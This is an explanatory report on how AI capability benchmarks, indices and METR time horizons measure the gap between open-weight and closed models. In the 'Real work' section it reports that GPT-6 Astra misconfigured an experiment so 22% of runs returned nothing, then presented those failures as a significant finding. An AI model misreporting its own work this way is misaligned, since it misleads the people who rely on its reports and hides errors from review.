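Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested prediction more directly in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They ran 65 AI models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They fitted a statistical model to the results of 55 of the AI models, then predicted the other ten's scores on tasks those ten had not taken. They repeated this with 20 different divisions of the models. From a new model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions, they could predict its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error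 below 7 percentage points. With 128 questions, the error fell below 6 points.

Krumdick and colleagues' statistical model gives each AI model a general ability that counts on every question, plus several narrower abilities that count on only some. It predicted scores better than a version with a single ability, so one number captures much of the pattern but loses some useful information. The 112 tasks were new only to the ten models whose scores were being predicted. The researchers estimated the difficulty of each question from the results of the other 55 models, so the method can't predict scores on a kind of task that no model has been tested on. Their main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, although a preliminary check suggests that the results apply to them too.

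Epoch AI offers two explanations for the agreement between benchmarks. One deep ability may improve everything at once, or many separate abilities may rise together because customers want them all and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look about the same either way, but the forecast for open models would differ. If the abilities are separate, a developer with less money has to choose among them, and its models will fall behind on whatever it leaves out.

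### Weights and profiles

The weights in an index can decide which of two models comes first. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (Moreira and Lumburovska, 2026) reports scores that can illustrate this. Its benchmark, OpenWSP, tests whether an AI agent can understand and change a small language model by working directly on the model's parameters, without the usual training methods. In "read" tasks, the agent works out how the small model was made or altered. In "edit" tasks, it changes a specified behaviour, and in "skill" tasks, it makes the model better at a task such as writing database queries.

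Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 28.8 on read tasks, 49.0 on edit tasks and 31.0 on skill tasks. GPT-6.1 Terra scores 53.3, 38.9 and 14.5. The published index averages 168 scored tests, 94 of which are skill tests, so skill makes up more than half of the index.

| Weights for read, edit and skill | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| 26%, 18%, 56% (as published) | 33.7 | 29.0 |
| One third each | 36.3 | 35.6 |
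| 50%, 25%, 25% | 34.4 | 40.0 |

Sonnet leads by almost 5 points under the published weights and trails by more than 5 under the last set. The right weights depend on what the user needs.

GPT-6.1 Sol leads in every category of this benchmark, so no weighting of the categories could put an open-weight model ahead of it. But depending on the weighting, its lead over Qwen3.8-27B, the best open-weight model in the study, could be anywhere from 33 points (skill tasks only) to 57 (read tasks only).

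The rankings of leading models also showed a similar change between versions of the Intelligence Index. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on an outdated version, while the two tied at 53 on the version current in September. On the ECI, GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

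Models with equal scores can have different strengths. Improvado, a marketing software company, compared the same two models and recommended Claude Fable 5.1 for writing, long documents and careful analysis, and GPT-6 Astra for mathematics and for agents that operate a computer. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* also found Astra strongest at using a computer and Fable at long tasks with many tools, though it relied partly on the developers' figures.

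Open-weight models show the same pattern at much lower scores. MiniMax-M2.7 and Inkling 2 Mini score 4.5 and 4.1 on OpenWSP. MiniMax leads 13.8 to 7.8 on read tasks but scores almost zero on edit tasks, where Inkling scores 6.6. With scores this low, a few lucky answers could account for some of the difference.

Specialised models are the bigger concern for anyone watching for dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its field. Anyone can train an open-weight model further on one subject, so it could become dangerous in that subject without its index score rising.

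### How long a model reasons

An index score also doesn't show how many tokens a model used to reach it. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 used about 43,000 output tokens per task, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1. At the same generation speed, a user would wait about 65% longer for each task. GLM-5.2's ECI is only about one point higher, which is less than the uncertainty in either score. Newer models don't always use more tokens, though, since Kimi K3 scored higher than Kimi K2.6 with fewer.

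Moreira and Lumburovska measured the effect within a single model by running Qwen3.8-27B with and without reasoning:

| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWSP score | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Output tokens per run | 234,000 | 23,000 |
| Cost per run | $0.83 | $0.18 |

Reasoning used ten times as many tokens and added 3.4 points, a gain just within the statistical error. It helped mainly on read and edit tasks and hardly at all on skill tasks. On a laptop that generates 22 tokens per second, a run would take almost three hours with reasoning and about 17 minutes without it.

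The ECI can't show this trade-off because Epoch AI keeps only each model's best result. Two models with the same ECI may take very different amounts of time to finish the same job on a laptop. A chart of score against tokens or cost would be more useful to a laptop owner than a single ranking.

More tokens do not always mean better answers. GPT-6.1 Sol generated about a tenth as many tokens per run as Qwen3.8-27B did with reasoning, and scored 51.

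### Unfamiliar tests

The gap of more than 43 points on OpenWSP is far larger than the 11 points by which Qwen3.8-27B trailed the leading closed model on the Intelligence Index in August. Working directly on a network's parameters is a new kind of task, and few developers are likely to have trained their models for it. We would expect this result if open models' abilities carried over to unfamiliar work less well than closed models' do.

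However, the study doesn't fairly test the full range of leading open-weight models. Moreira and Lumburovska ran four open-weight models, which did not include Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. The closed models ran through their developers' command-line programs, which automatically shorten long conversations. The open models used a plain chat connection, and the test software deleted the oldest parts of a conversation once it became too long.

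The small closed models did about as badly as the open ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 8.9 and GPT-6 Luna scored 6.8, with Qwen3.8-27B between them. Much of the gap may therefore be due to model size rather than whether a model is closed or open. Testing the largest open models would help settle this.

The total also doesn't show that the models failed in different ways. Claude Haiku 5.5 returned the small model unchanged in 67% of its edit and skill runs, not counting those that its developer's safety filter stopped. MiniMax-M2.7 made changes in 98% of its runs, but 84% of its edits scored zero. To improve them, a developer would need to get Claude Haiku 5.5 to keep trying and MiniMax-M2.7 to make edits that work.

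### Real work

Leading models now do very well on many tests, but those scores don't show whether they can do ordinary office work without help. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its employees do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

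One failure shows why the missing 35% matters. GPT-6 Astra ran a trial experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who trusted the report would have been misled, and finding the mistake takes someone who understands the experiment.

The number of usable results can also rise much later than the score. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently, it will meet all ten in only about 1% of attempts. To succeed in half its attempts, it would have to meet each requirement 93% of the time. Steady improvement could therefore save little work for some time and then suddenly save a lot. Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right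 the first time.

In a follow-up published on 17 November, Hong (2026) gave Epoch AI's tasks to six newer models, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Still, none met the standard for employees. An open model that scores below these two on the ECI is unlikely to do better, though it could still be good enough for someone willing to correct its work.

Results on research tasks are similar. Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the models had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This was an early version of the test with only one paper for comparison, so the figure may not be typical.

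These results suggest that models are better at tasks whose answers a computer can check. Developers can train models on such tasks automatically by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI notes that the measures on which it found faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, and that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. An index built mainly from checkable tasks could therefore measure progress on those tasks accurately but overstate progress in general.

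### Several gaps behind one number

In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that open models will keep trailing closed ones but objects to describing the gap with a single measure. He notes that the abilities developers compete on change every 12 to 18 months. After ChatGPT, developers focused on conversation, mathematics and simple code, then on harder programming and agent tasks. Leading companies are now starting to train models for accounting, law and healthcare.

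Each change requires new training data. Programmers have published vast amounts of code, but much less legal and accounting material is public. The leading American companies pay very high prices for new practice environments, where models attempt realistic tasks and receive rewards. Lambert says followers, often Chinese companies, buy the same environments later at a steep discount. By his account, open models catch up quickly on established tasks while closed models move ahead on new ones.

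A single lag can hide differences between tasks. If open models are two months behind on half the tasks in an index and ten months behind on the other half, the average lag of six months is wrong for both halves. Dborin's figures from the Intelligence Index fit this pattern, since the lag in coding had fallen to a month or two while most other lags had grown. The wider gap on version 5.0 of the index is weaker evidence, because several things changed at once.

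Lambert thinks Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American companies do, but he calls it naive to attribute their success to this. He considers their models "genuinely strong" but less robust in use. For example, they handle long texts less well, and users have to restart their agents more often. Open models are far behind on a few unusual tests, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but surprisingly good on many others.

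Closed models can disappoint in the same way. Lambert cites Google's Gemini 3, which had excellent benchmark results but which few people used for agent work. Benchmarks can therefore overstate or understate the gap that users experience between open and closed models.

His argument is strongest if abilities are mostly separate and developers have to pay to develop each one. If training on code also made models much better at law, open developers would get some of that improvement free. There is little evidence on this, because researchers rarely know what data a model was trained on and can't easily tell which tasks are new to it.

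### Measuring task length instead

METR measures a model's ability in human working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. If a model has a one-hour horizon and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, it will complete a third of two-hour tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks.

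The main advantage over an index is that minutes have a natural zero, so a time horizon can double in the ordinary sense.

Doubling a model's time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steeply beyond half an hour. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

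This may explain why open models' time horizons grew much faster up to DeepSeek-V3 than afterwards. The rise from 2.2 to 18 minutes lies entirely within the range where difficulty hardly changes, while the later rise to 54 minutes goes beyond it. If Fithian is right, the apparent slowdown on long tasks in 2025 came at least partly from the scale.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, some of which come from only a few people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error matters little when comparing an open model with a closed one on the same tasks, because it affects both.

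Time horizons also cover a narrow range of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that all the original tasks were in software or research. Few were long, and *How to game the METR plot* argues that, with only 14 tasks at the relevant lengths, Moonshot or DeepSeek could sharply raise its time horizon by training on machine-learning and cybersecurity exercises. METR (2026) later increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which makes the result harder to raise this way.

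Even the larger set couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That limit affects closed models first, so open models should remain measurable for longer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reported that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the much longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, none of which METR's staff found useful.

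Horizons on test tasks can also be far longer than those in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from ECI scores with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies may define tasks and success differently from METR, so the exact ratios mean little. Even so, converting an open model's ECI into hours of real work would be unwise.

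### Scales of cognitive demand

Another option is to describe each model with a profile of its abilities. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues introduced ADeLe, which rates every question on 18 scales. The scales cover demands such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of particular fields, and run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A language model assigns the ratings using written descriptions of each level. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly.

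Suppose an open model and a closed model both reach level 4 in reasoning, but in scientific knowledge the open model reaches only level 2 while the closed one reaches level 4. An average would show a moderate gap. The separate scores show that the open model should do well on a hard logic puzzle but badly on a question about obscure chemistry, and that a search tool might help it. Separate scores are particularly useful for small open models, which tend to reason better than their factual knowledge would suggest.

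The ratings apply to the questions, so adding a model doesn't change existing profiles, and researchers can add older open-weight models at any time.

The original work covers 15 AI models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, making it much smaller than the dataset Krumdick and colleagues later built. The questions came from existing benchmarks, so the results are weak evidence of how models would handle week-long projects, and developers may have trained on some of the questions. Researchers would also need harder questions to tell apart models that correctly answer almost everything at the highest difficulty level.

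The profile's detail makes it harder to compare AI with hardware, because it gives 18 rates of progress and anyone who wants a single rate has to choose weights again.
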